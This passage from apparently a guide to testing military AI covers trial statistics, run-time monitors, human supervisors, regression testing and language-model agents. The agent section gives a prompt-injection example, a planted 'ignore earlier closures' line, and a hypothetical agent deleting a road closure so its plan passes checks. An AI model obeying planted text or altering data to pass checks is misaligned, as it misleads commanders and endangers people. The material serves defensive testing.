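However, the result applies only to simulated encounters. Suppose that in 1 real encounter in 10,000, the dust has a texture that the simulation can't reproduce, and the detector misses the person every time. The truck could pass all three million simulated trials and still have 100 times the permitted failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating assumptions like the simulation's realism cautiously, by supposing that the system fails whenever they are false. If testers find no important difference between the simulation and reality in 2,995 live comparisons, they can conclude only that such differences affect fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000. By this reasoning, they can't claim a failure rate much below 1 in 1,000, however many simulations they run.

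Another reply is to add a second safeguard so that the model itself can be less reliable. If the camera and the radar miss people independently, and each misses 1 in 1,000, both will miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Only with that independence might about 3,000 approaches with both sensors recording be enough. Suppose instead that 1 encounter in 10,000 involves someone lying in a rut, where neither sensor can detect them. Each sensor could still meet its limit of 1 in 1,000, but the truck would fail 100 times too often. The testers would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no such case in 2,995 trials.

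Experience with ordinary software suggests this is a real danger. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly. Similarly, every sensor may have trouble detecting a person lying in a rut.

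*Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, extends a method that avoids measuring this dependence, which Littlewood developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. One channel needs a low failure rate, and the other must be so simple that it may contain no faults at all. If the first fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the probability that the second has any fault is 1 in 100, the combined failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The radar's hand-written braking rule might meet the second requirement, but the radar as a whole would not if it sometimes fails to detect people, so the method can't support this design without a better sensor. A monitor or a human supervisor would also need separate evidence.

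The most convincing reply is to change how people use the truck. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't demonstrate the failure rates that avionics require, but questions whether the software has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

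For the truck, fences and escorts might reduce encounters from 1,000 to 10 over its lifetime. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters would then meet the target, and ten trucks could complete the 29,956 trials in about six weeks. Someone would have to count encounters to check that the fences and escorts reduced them that much, but this is far easier than showing that a detector fails at most once in a million encounters. The truck would also be less useful on routes without fences and escorts.

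### What breaks the formula

The formula applies to independent trials, which testers can easily overcount. At about 35 pictures per approach, 86 approaches produce more than 2,995 pictures, but 86 failure-free approaches show only that the failure rate is below 3.4 per cent. Approaches can also depend on one another. Suppose testers make 3,000 approaches over 30 days, and the light on each day determines whether all of that day's approaches succeed or fail. They have only 30 independent trials, which give an upper limit of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate.

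The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Suppose the truck fails in 1 per cent of encounters at dusk and 0.01 per cent in daylight. If 5 per cent of the trials take place at dusk, the average failure rate in the trials is about 0.06 per cent. If the army then uses the truck at dusk half the time, the rate rises to about 0.5 per cent, although neither the truck nor the detector has changed. Testers can recalculate the average for a new mission only if they know the failure rate in each condition it involves.

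Even a representative sample can underestimate the failure rate when an enemy causes failures deliberately. If a pattern on clothing hides a person from the sensors and occurs by chance in 1 encounter in 10 million, three million random trials would have only about a 26 per cent chance of including it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can use it every time, raising the failure rate in those encounters to 100 per cent. Testers should look for such weaknesses with deliberate attacks and report the results separately, because random trials cannot measure how often an enemy will exploit those weaknesses.

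Finally, every trial must test the same version of the system. If developers retrain the detector after a failure, they may correct one mistake and introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Suppose developers retrain every week and testers run 480 approaches on each version. Even with no failures, they can show only that each version fails in fewer than about 1 in 160 encounters, unless they have good reason to think that earlier results still apply.

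### How to word the finding

"The truck passed all its safety tests" gives a decision maker almost nothing to use, and "99.9 per cent reliable" hides the unit. A useful finding gives the number of trials and failures, the unit, the confidence level, the conditions and the exact version. It should also mention any failures of earlier versions, since the Department of Defense expects testers to keep the whole history of a system's reliability. For the truck, the finding might read:

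*Detector version 12 was on the truck for 3,000 approaches to dummies, chosen at random from the planned mix of routes, light and weather. The truck stopped in time in all of them. With 95 per cent confidence, it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters of this kind. If a truck meets people 1,000 times in its life, this result can't rule out a 63 per cent chance that it will hit someone, so the trials alone do not support a rating below High. They included no snow, nobody lying down and no attempt to deceive the sensors. The result applies only to this version of the detector, on this truck, at speeds up to 40 km/h. Version 11 failed twice in 900 approaches, both times at dusk.*

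## Testing monitors and human supervision

A few thousand trials cannot show that the supply truck's detector is safe enough on its own, so the programme also has to rely on a second piece of software or a soldier watching a screen to intervene when the detector is wrong. Either can fail, so testers have to find out how often and in what conditions.

### How run-time assurance works

In run-time assurance, engineers pair a learned model with a simpler, more dependable fallback. A third component, the decision module or monitor, switches between them while the system runs. Under MIL-STD-882E, this kind of engineered feature ranks above warnings and procedures.

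Suppose the truck's engineers have replaced the radar with a laser scanner, which outlines objects more sharply but works less well in dust. When the truck relies on the camera's detector, it drives at up to 40 km/h. The fallback is hand-written software that uses only the scanner, keeps to 10 km/h and stops for any object in the path, even a bush. At that speed the truck needs only about 2.4 metres to stop. The sequence is as follows:

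1. The camera sends a new picture to the detector, and the scanner sends new measurements to the fallback. Both programs run all the time.
2. The detector reports the people it has found, and the fallback works out its own speed and braking commands.
3. The decision module judges whether the detector is dependable for this particular picture.
4. If it is, the truck follows the detector. If not, the truck follows the fallback and slows down.
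5. The module keeps checking and returns control to the detector when conditions improve.

For the third step, the Department of Defense suggests four questions. Is the system in a state that was rare or unknown during training? Is the input outside the range of the developers' data? Is the output outside the range they observed? Would a very small change in the input alter the output? For example, if the detector reports 200 people on an empty road, asking the third question should reveal the error.

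None of these checks directly shows whether an answer is right. Suppose a man in a gravel-coloured coat is lying on a sunny road. The picture resembles thousands of training pictures of empty roads, "nobody there" is the most common output, and slight changes in brightness don't alter it. The picture passes all four checks, so the truck keeps driving. A monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions well may still miss a confident mistake in familiar ones, so testers need examples of both.

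To build the monitor, the engineers may need the testers' earlier results, such as a list of conditions in which the detector fails. Testers should then evaluate the finished monitor on different failures, because the engineers will have tuned it to catch the known ones.

### What testers have to verify

The Department of Defense lists six things for testers to verify. The tests in the right-hand column are possibilities for the truck.

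| What to verify | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The monitor can tell in real time when the model is and is not dependable | Replay approaches in which the detector failed, mixed with many in which it succeeded |
| Switching to the fallback and back is timely, effective and reliable | Drive towards a dust cloud at 40 km/h and time each step until the truck has slowed |
| The fallback is adequate in the cases where it takes over | Drive on the scanner alone in dust, past standing and lying dummies |
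| The parts do not interact in harmful ways | Make long convoy runs in changing light and dust |
| If a person is the fallback, attention, fatigue, response time and bias cause no problems | Hand control to a soldier late in an uneventful shift |
| The whole arrangement works with the power and cooling available | Run both programs and the monitor for hours on the hottest expected day |

The monitor can fail to intervene when the detector misses a person, or intervene when the detector has made no mistake. Suppose the detector misses 20 people in 10,000 encounters, and the monitor switches to the fallback in 15 of those cases but also in 2 per cent of the other 9,980, or about 200. Only 15 of its roughly 215 interventions are necessary. A more cautious monitor would catch more of the misses but slow the truck needlessly more often, so testers should report the rates of both errors.

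Switching also takes time and distance. Suppose dust cuts the camera's view to 10 metres. With the braking assumptions used so far, the truck can stop within that distance only below about 26 km/h. Slowing from 40 to 26 km/h takes about 15 metres, including the distance travelled during a half-second reaction time. A monitor that reacts only once the truck is inside the cloud therefore reacts too late to protect someone standing just inside the edge.

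Harmful interactions can arise even when every part meets its specification. At 40 km/h the truck's wheels raise dust, and a tailwind may blow it in front of the camera. The monitor switches to the fallback, the truck slows and the dust settles. The monitor then switches back, and the truck speeds up and raises more dust. This cycle repeats, so the driver behind is following a truck that brakes every half-minute. Engineers could make the monitor wait longer before switching back, but testers would have to check that change too.

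Power and cooling can affect safety too, because the extra software may overheat the computer and delay the detector's reports.

Run-time assurance also makes failures harder to diagnose. When the truck hits a dummy, the fault may lie in the detector, the monitor, the switch or the fallback, and testers can't tell which unless they have recorded all four. DoD therefore advises testers to tell developers early how much money and time testing a planned monitor would take.

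### When one cause defeats two safeguards

If the scanner can also apply the brakes at full speed, whichever program is in control, the truck no longer depends on the monitor to detect that the camera has missed someone. The camera misses 2 people in 1,000, and trials in clear air show that the scanner catches 95 per cent of the people the camera misses. If the scanner did as well in all conditions, both would miss the same person in 0.002 × 0.05 of encounters, or 1 in 10,000.

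But a fifth of the camera's misses happen in dust, where the scanner catches only half of them. The combined rate is

0.002 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.00028

or 2.8 in 10,000. If each of 500 trucks meets people 1,000 times in its life, the fleet would hit about 140 people instead of 50. Dust accounts for a fifth of the camera's misses but 71 per cent of the cases in which both sensors fail. Even the lower rate is about 100 times the truck's target.

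Testers therefore need to measure the scanner on the people the camera misses. Its detection rate for people in general can be misleading, because the camera misses only 0.2 per cent of them. A scanner that detects 99 per cent of all people could still miss everyone the camera misses.

Random approaches produce too few such cases. To collect 100 camera misses, testers would need about 50,000 approaches, and only about 20 of the misses would be in dust. It is much quicker to stage conditions in which the camera often fails and record both sensors. Covering the lens would be quicker still, and it would show whether the scanner can stop the truck by itself. But the air in front of the scanner would stay clear, so the test would leave out the dust that makes both sensors fail.

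Testers should also put more effort into dust than its share of the misses suggests. If they can study 100 camera misses, a proportional split would be 80 in clear air and 20 in dust. The most precise estimate of the combined rate comes from a split in proportion to

(share of camera misses) × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the scanner's catch rate in each condition. This gives 0.8 × 0.22 for clear air and 0.2 × 0.5 for dust, or about 64 cases and 36. The testers then weight the two results by 80 and 20 per cent to get the overall rate. They have to change those weights if the army moves the trucks. If half of the camera's misses occurred in dust, the combined rate would be 5.5 in 10,000, even if the camera missed no more people overall.

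Safeguards can share many other weaknesses. One splash of mud may cover both the camera and the scanner if engineers mount them side by side. A wrong speed reading could make both braking programs brake too late, and one power fault could shut both down. Testers can look for such causes on the wiring diagram, then create each fault on purpose and watch what every safeguard does. The supervisor is not fully independent either, because the supervisor's video comes from the truck's camera.

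### What the autonomous systems guidebook adds

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion to its AI guidebook, treats run-time assurance as a way to make tests safer as well as a feature of the finished system. The monitor forms a "wrapper" around the software under test and can take over if the software does something dangerous. If developers want to try five new detectors on the truck, testers can keep the same wrapper for all of them and attempt riskier manoeuvres than they otherwise would.

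DoD describes this wrapper as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same response, but allows machine learning in the part that recognises abnormal behaviour. A learned monitor may have blind spots of its own, and it may share some with the detector if developers train both on the same pictures. Testers should therefore examine a learned monitor as thoroughly as any other learned model.

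According to the guidebook, a validated monitor reduces the strength of evidence needed for certification. This is reasonable if the monitor prevents the accident whatever the learned model does. It would be a mistake to accept weaker evidence for the truck's detector because of a scanner that testers had validated only in clear air. MIL-STD-882E makes no such allowance for the truck, whose software would remain at criticality index 1 even with an independent safeguard.

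A monitor also needs a defined boundary between safe and unsafe operation, and DoD calls defining that boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge. The truck's stopping distance depends on its load, the slope and the road surface. If wet gravel halves its braking force, the truck needs 36 metres to stop from 40 km/h instead of 21. A monitor set for dry gravel would then act 15 metres too late.

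DoD's range of responses runs from an alert to a recovery manoeuvre or a safe shutdown. The Cruise accident showed that stopping is not always safe. Testers of the truck should trigger a shutdown on a slope, in a bend, in convoy and just after a collision. They should also crash the detector's program, fill the computer's memory and send it invalid data, then check that the truck reports the fault and still stops.

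The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) is meant partly to help operators understand how to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Programmes that depart from the guide's safety precepts should record their engineering reasons, and the authority that accepts risk should review any effect on the system's risk.

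Testers are advised to start live testing small and alternate between large batches of simulated runs and a few realistic tests that check the simulated results. They can drop conditions in which the software obviously fails or easily succeeds. If a realistic test contradicts the simulation, they correct the simulation and repeat the affected runs. The Department of Defense regards simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

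Between simulation and a fully live trial on a closed track, testers can use a real vehicle with simulated hazards. The truck could drive on an empty range while a computer inserts an artificial pedestrian into its data. This lets testers check the brakes, the switching and the supervisor's response without endangering anyone. It can't show how the real camera and scanner perform in dust, so trials with dummies are still necessary. Testers can also try the software first on a substitute vehicle, such as a light cart with the truck's sensors.

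In one example from the guidebook, a drone controlled by a neural network had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before its test flights, a team of experts used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for commands that could cause harm. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The issues included ambiguous handovers between the human and the software, inadequate protection to keep the drone within its flight limits, and a manoeuvre for returning control to the human that might itself have been unsafe. The case does not show how many accidents the changes prevented, or whether another method would have found the same issues. But it is good evidence that a programme can complete its required reviews and still have weak safeguards.

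### The supervisor as a safeguard

The guidebook describes three forms of human supervision. A human in the loop approves or rejects each of the system's recommendations, a human on the loop watches and steps in when necessary, and a system with the human out of the loop acts alone. The truck's supervisor is on the loop, so testers should focus on whether the truck gives a useful warning and whether the supervisor responds in time. They should also test transitions between these forms and what happens when the supervisor is unexpectedly absent.

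Many systems rely on a human to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check this assumption effectively, according to David Helmer of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. He also said that testers often overlook cases in which a human overrules a machine that was right. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the conference session in Seoul where he made these points. They were one expert's judgements, not experimental results. A year later, the Department of Defense still described its models and measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems as neither comprehensive nor mature.

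A supervisor may have too little time to help. In missile defence, an operator may be unable to assess an incoming weapon before it arrives, and may just trust the system or refuse to trust it. The supply truck's supervisor has a similar problem, because stopping the truck by radio takes about 38 metres, while a truck that is working properly need not brake until it is 21 metres from a pedestrian. The supervisor must therefore decide before they can tell whether the truck will brake on its own. They can either trust it or stop it for every pedestrian, which defeats the purpose of automation.

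Marking each person the truck has detected on the supervisor's video could help the supervisor notice anyone the truck has missed. If people become visible at 60 metres, the supervisor's reaction and the video and radio delays must together take no more than four seconds. Testers should report how many supervisors met that limit, because an average can be misleading. If nine supervisors take two seconds and the tenth takes twelve, the average is three seconds, but the truck hits someone in one case out of ten.

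Testers could measure the supervisor's main weaknesses like this:

| Weakness | Measure |
|---|---|
| Workload | Response times with one, two and four trucks, plus the supervisor's own rating of the effort |
| Fatigue | Responses to the same danger early and late in a shift |
| Boredom | Time spent looking at the screens during uneventful hours, from eye tracking |
| Over-trust | Share of the truck's errors that the supervisor lets pass |
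| Under-trust | Share of correct actions that the supervisor overrules |

Over-trust and under-trust both matter when a programme chooses between designs. If a machine is right in a share r of cases, and a human corrects a share c of its errors but overrules a share o of its correct choices, the team is right in

r(1 − o) + (1 − r)c

of cases. Suppose machine A is right 95 per cent of the time, but its display is so confusing that the human corrects only 10 per cent of its errors and overrules 2 per cent of its correct choices. The team is right 93.6 per cent of the time, so the machine would do better alone. Machine B is right only 90 per cent of the time, but the human corrects 70 per cent of its errors and overrules 1 per cent of its correct choices, and the team is right 96.1 per cent of the time. Helmer and colleagues make the same point with 95 and 90 per cent machines, and say that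 measuring this trade-off remains an open problem.

Human supervision is harder to test than software, partly because testers can run software millions of times but can recruit only tens of people for most systems. Boredom makes this problem worse, because a supervisor rarely needs to intervene. At 40 km/h, a truck takes 5,000 hours to cover its 200,000 kilometres, and its camera misses two people in that time. A supervisor watching four moving trucks would see one such miss in about 625 hours. The scanner would catch most of these, so the supervisor would be the only remaining safeguard against an accident about once in 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time shifts.

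A realistic trial would give each soldier several quiet hours and then one unannounced failure. If 30 soldiers take part and all respond in time, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that soldiers would fail to respond in time to fewer than about 10 per cent of such failures. Ten failures per shift would produce 300 results, but the soldiers would soon start to expect them. The results would also not be independent, because each soldier would produce ten of them. Testers can use trials with frequent failures to compare displays, and quiet trials to check whether soldiers stay attentive.

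A good trial result may not hold in the conditions where supervision matters most. Suppose the supervisor catches 90 per cent of joint sensor failures in clear air but none in dust, because the video shows only a brown cloud. The combined rate would fall from 2.8 to about 2.1 in 10,000, so a supervisor who seemed 90 per cent effective in a clear-air trial would prevent only about a quarter of the accidents.

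A successful stop can also be luck. If the supervisor halts the truck because of a pothole and happens to save a person nobody has noticed, the log will show a correct intervention. The Department of Defense doesn't consider good outcomes enough to evaluate human-machine teams, and wants testers to find out whether decisions were made for valid reasons. In the truck example, they could record where the supervisor was looking and ask afterwards what prompted the stop.

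Testers should also run the same simulated approaches with nobody watching, to see how much difference the supervisor makes. If the truck fails in 30 of 200 difficult approaches without a supervisor and in 27 with one, the programme has little reason to count the supervisor as a safeguard. Soldiers in service would probably do worse than the supervisors in the test, since they would see such failures far less often.

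## Testing retrained models, language models and AI agents

The finding about the supply truck applied to version 12 of its detector, on one truck, at speeds up to 40 km/h. When developers deliver version 13, testers can't assume that any of it still holds, but they seldom have time to repeat 3,000 approaches. They have to choose which tests to repeat, and they need a way to notice unannounced changes. Both are harder when the system contains a language model that can take actions.

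### Why a finding belongs to one version in one setting

Retraining can change every parameter in a detector, so no part of it is certain to behave as before, whereas fixing one routine in a conventional program leaves the other routines the same. The Department of Defense expects developers to keep retraining models and concludes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past". Evaluators therefore have to judge versions that nobody has tested yet.

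A finding can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A dirty camera lens may make a detector less effective, and an enemy who learns how the truck behaves may change tactics to exploit it.

A hypothetical update shows why a better average is not enough. Developers add thousands of pictures of people standing and walking, and deliver version 13. In clear air, the laser scanner catches 97 per cent of the upright people whom the camera misses, but only half of those lying down. Over 100,000 encounters, the two versions would perform like this:

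| | Encounters | Camera misses, version 12 | Camera misses, version 13 | Both sensors miss, version 12 | Both sensors miss, version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright people | 99,900 | 190 | 100 | 5.7 | 3 |
| People lying down | 100 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100,000 | 200 | 140 | 10.7 | 23 |

Version 13 raises the detector's accuracy from 99.80 to 99.86 per cent, but the truck would hit more than twice as many people because the new mistakes occur where the scanner is weakest.

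A random sample of 10,000 encounters would probably not reveal that version 13 misses more people lying down than version 12 does. The sample would include only about ten such people. Version 12 would miss about one of them and version 13 about four, a difference that could easily be chance. With 200 recorded approaches to people on the ground, the testers would expect about 20 misses from version 12 and 80 from version 13.

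### Choosing which tests to repeat

A regression test repeats an earlier test to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) covers regression tests for software that teams release in small, frequent steps. If a team can't repeat every test, it should at least repeat those for the changed module and for any module that interacts with it while the program runs. A change that affects the whole design, such as new encryption for all communications, needs broader testing. The choice of tests should depend on the risk to the mission.

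Other software may depend on a module's mistakes, sometimes without anyone knowing. On the truck, engineers tuned the monitor to recognise version 12's failures. If version 13 fails in different conditions, the unchanged monitor may not switch to the fallback. Testers should therefore retest the monitor and the scanner with every new detector.

For systems that keep learning, DoD wants regression tests to cover worst-case as well as average performance. The truck's regression set could have three parts:

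- a fresh random sample of ordinary encounters, to measure the average;
- every known failure, including version 11's two failures at dusk, the worst cases from simulation and any near misses in service;
- a fixed number of cases for each dangerous condition in the hazard entry, however rare it is on the road.

Testers learn more by running both versions on the same recordings and comparing the results for each recording than by comparing two averages. Version 13 has 60 fewer misses than version 12, but it may have corrected 110 misses and introduced 50 new ones, which the testers should examine.

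As with other test data, developers should not train on the regression set. Testers can describe each failure to them and share a few examples, but withhold the rest. DoD sensibly advises removing duplicates and tests of discarded code, but testers should be slow to drop other old cases, because a learned model may fail a case that its last five versions passed.

Different changes call for different tests:

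| Change | What testers should question | What to repeat or add |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Every earlier result for the detector | The whole regression set, a new search for failures, and live trials for the gravest hazards |
| New camera | Whether old recordings still resemble what the detector sees | New recordings, validation of the simulated images, and timing tests |
| New theatre of operations | Whether the data and the hazard list fit local people, roads and weather | Local recordings, a review of the hazard list, and trials in unfamiliar conditions |
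| Supplier's update to the truck's computer | Whether reports still arrive on time and unchanged | A comparison of old and new outputs on the same inputs, then stopping trials |

### Watching for drift

Drift is a decline in a model's performance as its surroundings or its use change. Engineers usually look for it by comparing recent inputs with the data behind the model. Suppose 20 per cent of the truck's training pictures are dark, 60 per cent medium and 20 per cent bright, while last month's pictures were 45, 45 and 10 per cent. A simple measure of the difference is half the sum of the gaps:

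(|45 − 20| + |45 − 60| + |10 − 20|) / 2 = 25

At least 25 per cent of last month's pictures would have to move to another group for the two distributions to match.

This warning does not measure the detector's errors. The detector may handle dark pictures well, or it may be failing because of something unrelated to brightness, such as a new kind of camouflage cloth. To measure errors, testers need to know who was on the road.

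The scanner can supply part of that information. With version 12, the camera misses 2 people in 1,000, and in clear air the scanner catches 95 per cent of those. If the fleet has 10,000 encounters a month, it should log about 19 cases in which the scanner stopped a truck for someone the camera had missed. An alarm set at 30 cases a month would give a false warning only about once every seven years. But the count leaves out anyone both sensors missed, so cloth that hides people from both would not trigger the alarm.

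To produce this count, the trucks would have to keep recording the outputs of both sensors in service, although no single mission requires it.

### When to reopen a hazard entry

MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to manage hazards throughout a system's life, so each hazard entry should name the events that reopen it. DoD's AI office recommends setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention after fielding. For the truck's pedestrian hazard, the triggers could be:

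- a new version of the detector, the monitor or the braking software;
- a new camera, or a new position for the old one;
- use in a region, season or speed range that the tests did not cover;
- 30 or more camera misses in a month;
- any collision or near miss that the entry does not explain;
- a report that an enemy has found a way to hide people from the sensors;
- a fixed date, in case none of the other triggers detects a change.

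The programme could keep the trucks on the road after reopening an entry by running them at 10 km/h, using only the scanner, until the new results arrive.

The AI office also suggests fielding a new version in phases. If ten of the 500 trucks receive version 13 first, they will encounter about 200 people in a month. At version 12's miss rate, their cameras would probably miss nobody, so a month without a miss would rule out only a much higher miss rate.

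DoD's directive on autonomous weapons requires programmes to demonstrate, before fielding, that they can reprogram a system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Each correction creates another version to test, so programmes should count testing time when they estimate how quickly they can correct a fault. They also have to keep the test teams and equipment that a conventional programme might give up after fielding.

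### What language models change

Developers train a large language model on an enormous collection of documents, mainly to predict the next piece of text. These models are a form of generative AI, which produces text, images and other media. In February 2025 the Department of Defense said the testing of generative AI was still in its infancy.

Suppose the army gives the truck's command post a language-model assistant that reads road reports and proposes routes. The detector had one task, but soldiers can also ask the assistant to translate a message, estimate fuel or say whether a bridge will hold. People often use generative models for purposes their developers didn't train them for, and ChatGPT's ability to write programs surprised its developers. Testers may therefore have to find out which other tasks a model performs reliably. A programme can limit this work by restricting the assistant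 to a few tasks and having testers try to get around the restriction.

Many of these tasks have no single right answer. Two different routes may both be safe, so testers can't score a plan against an answer key. They can still check properties that every acceptable plan must have, such as using only bridges that can carry ten tonnes and avoiding every road the reports describe as closed. They can also run metamorphic tests, in which they reword a report without changing its meaning and check that the new plan avoids the same roads, as it should. Experts still have to judge whether a plan is sensible as a whole.

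### When the model can act

An agent is a model with added software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and carry out a task in many steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examines whether current methods can test agents that help commanders direct their forces. DoD launched a programme for such agents, called Agent Network, in June 2026. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. DoD promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

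The team extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. For each practice, they identified the assumptions it relies on about the system under test. They found eight assumptions in all and concluded that agents weaken every one. The examples in the table apply these assumptions to the route assistant after it becomes an agent that can search databases and dispatch trucks.

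| What testers usually assume | How the route agent could undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two orders to move a truck look alike, but one leaves a field hospital without water |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which reports to read |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | Someone connects a new weather service after the tests |
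| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on the last, and the agent remembers earlier trials |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while its software stays the same |
| The goal stays the same | The agent starts to favour fast deliveries over safe ones |
| Tested parts predict how the whole will behave | Two agents make sound plans that conflict |
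| A person can supervise the system | Orders arrive faster than anyone can check them |

Of the problems in testing AI agents, memory is the most closely related to retraining, because what an agent stores can change how it behaves. After a month of work, an agent may have recorded a guess that a road is safe as if it were a fact. The usual rules would not call for a retest, because the version number has not changed.

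Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing an agent themselves. Classified programmes may have solutions that the researchers could not see. How far each assumption fails depends on the agent's design. A programme that erases the agent's memory every night and keeps its list of tools fixed recovers much of the value of its tests, but the agent becomes less useful.

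### How to test an agent

Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims such as "the system is safe" lack support, but that testers could support narrower claims as methods mature. They derive ten of these narrower claims and assess possible evidence for each. They mostly leave human supervision to later work because it needs different methods.

Testers would begin by defining the agent's role and the conditions in which it may work. This idea comes from developers of self-driving cars, who specify the roads, weather and speeds they design a car for. It is harder to apply in war because an enemy will try to push the agent outside its limits.

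Testers also have to examine both the agent's steps and its answer. Suppose the fastest road is closed, and the agent deletes the closure from the database before it plans the route. The plan passes every check against the database, and only a record of the agent's actions reveals the fault. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If each of 50 steps succeeded 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the agent would complete only about 61 per cent of its tasks without an error. Real steps are not independent, so testers have to run each whole task many times, from the same starting memory.

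A second language model could grade the records, but these graders have weaknesses. In one comparison with expert judgements, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, which raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use such graders to explore results and decide what people should examine, not to certify a system.

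An agent that chooses what to read also creates a security problem. An enemy could plant the sentence "ignore earlier closures" in a road report, and the agent might treat it as an order. Checking the report's format would not catch the sentence, because it is ordinary text. Testers should plant such sentences and see what the agent does.

Engineers can use hand-written rules to limit an agent, as they can with the truck's detector. Conventional software can check each command before it takes effect and block any that would send a truck across a bridge that is too weak. But nobody can write an equally precise rule for "avoid places where a crowd might gather".

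To detect changes caused by memory, testers could keep a frozen copy of the agent they tested and regularly give it and the agent in use the same inputs. If the two start to differ by more than the normal variation between runs, testers could reopen the hazard entry. To find the cause, they could change one item in the memory at a time and keep everything else constant. Nobody yet knows how large a difference should trigger a retest, which Richard and colleagues name as a main unsolved problem.

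### Several agents and outside suppliers

Suppose one agent plans fuel, another plans routes and a third combines the two plans. The fuel plan assumes twelve trucks and the route plan assumes twenty. Each plan passes its own tests, and the error appears only when the two are combined. Mistakes can also gain credibility as agents pass them on, because "the bridge may be open" can become "the bridge is open" in the next agent's summary.

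A system may also be insecure even if each of its parts is secure. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. The experiment shows that testing each model alone is not enough, but the 43 per cent figure does not predict how often a military system would fail, because the attackers chose the combination.

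Testers can insert a known error into one agent's message and trace how it affects the other agents. They should retest the whole group whenever someone adds or replaces an agent. They need many runs, because normal variation can hide real effects. Seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported improvements smaller than the variation between identical runs. Buying every agent from one supplier is also risky, since agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake at once.

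Most armies will buy their language models instead of training them, and the supplier may decide when to replace a version. Contracts should therefore require the supplier to give testers advance notice of updates and let the programme stay on the old version until they have tested the new one. Testers can also send the model the same questions every day and look for unexplained changes in the answers.

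### Claude in US targeting

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how much already depends on language models. In Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

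These figures measure the system's speed, not its accuracy. If 1 per cent of the first day's targets had been wrong, the list would have contained ten errors, and reviewers would have had little time to find them. Wrongly listing a civilian building as a command post is far more serious than most errors the same model could make as an office assistant.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. It also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplier released a major model every three months, testers would receive a new one about every 11 days and would usually be working on two or three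 at once.

Kane and Chaudhry consider it necessary to remove old barriers to rapid adoption, but argue that DoD has not expanded its capacity for evaluation to match. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but did not name an office responsible for it or direct money to it. With a 30-day limit, testers can do little unless their regression set, hazard list and recording tools are ready before the model arrives.

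### What general benchmarks and red-teaming can establish

When time is short, evaluators may be tempted to rely on existing tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that developers use to compare models. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have given terms such as "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" new meanings that weaken established safety engineering.

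In their view, society first has to decide how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system meets that limit in a precisely defined use. They follow the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers can compare an estimated death rate with that limit. They can't do the same with a score of 95 per cent on general knowledge questions, because the score doesn't identify a hazard or measure a rate of harm. Similarly, an enemy with two years to search may find flaws that a red team missed in two weeks.

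Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a safety limit for defense systems, because AI fails differently and less predictably than humans do. This technical objection does not depend on their criticism of the AI industry's motives, which takes up much of the paper. MIL-STD-882E supports the objection, because its risk ratings apply to a particular accident in a particular system.

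The best argument for general tests is that they can reveal danger, even though they cannot prove safety. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94 per cent of the time. Such a model is a poor choice for looking up military units, whatever the mission's exact requirements. The benchmark dates from 2025, so newer models may do much better or worse, but testers can easily repeat it on each new version. Red-teaming can find hazards that nobody has listed, and a single reproducible failure is enough to open an entry in the hazard log.

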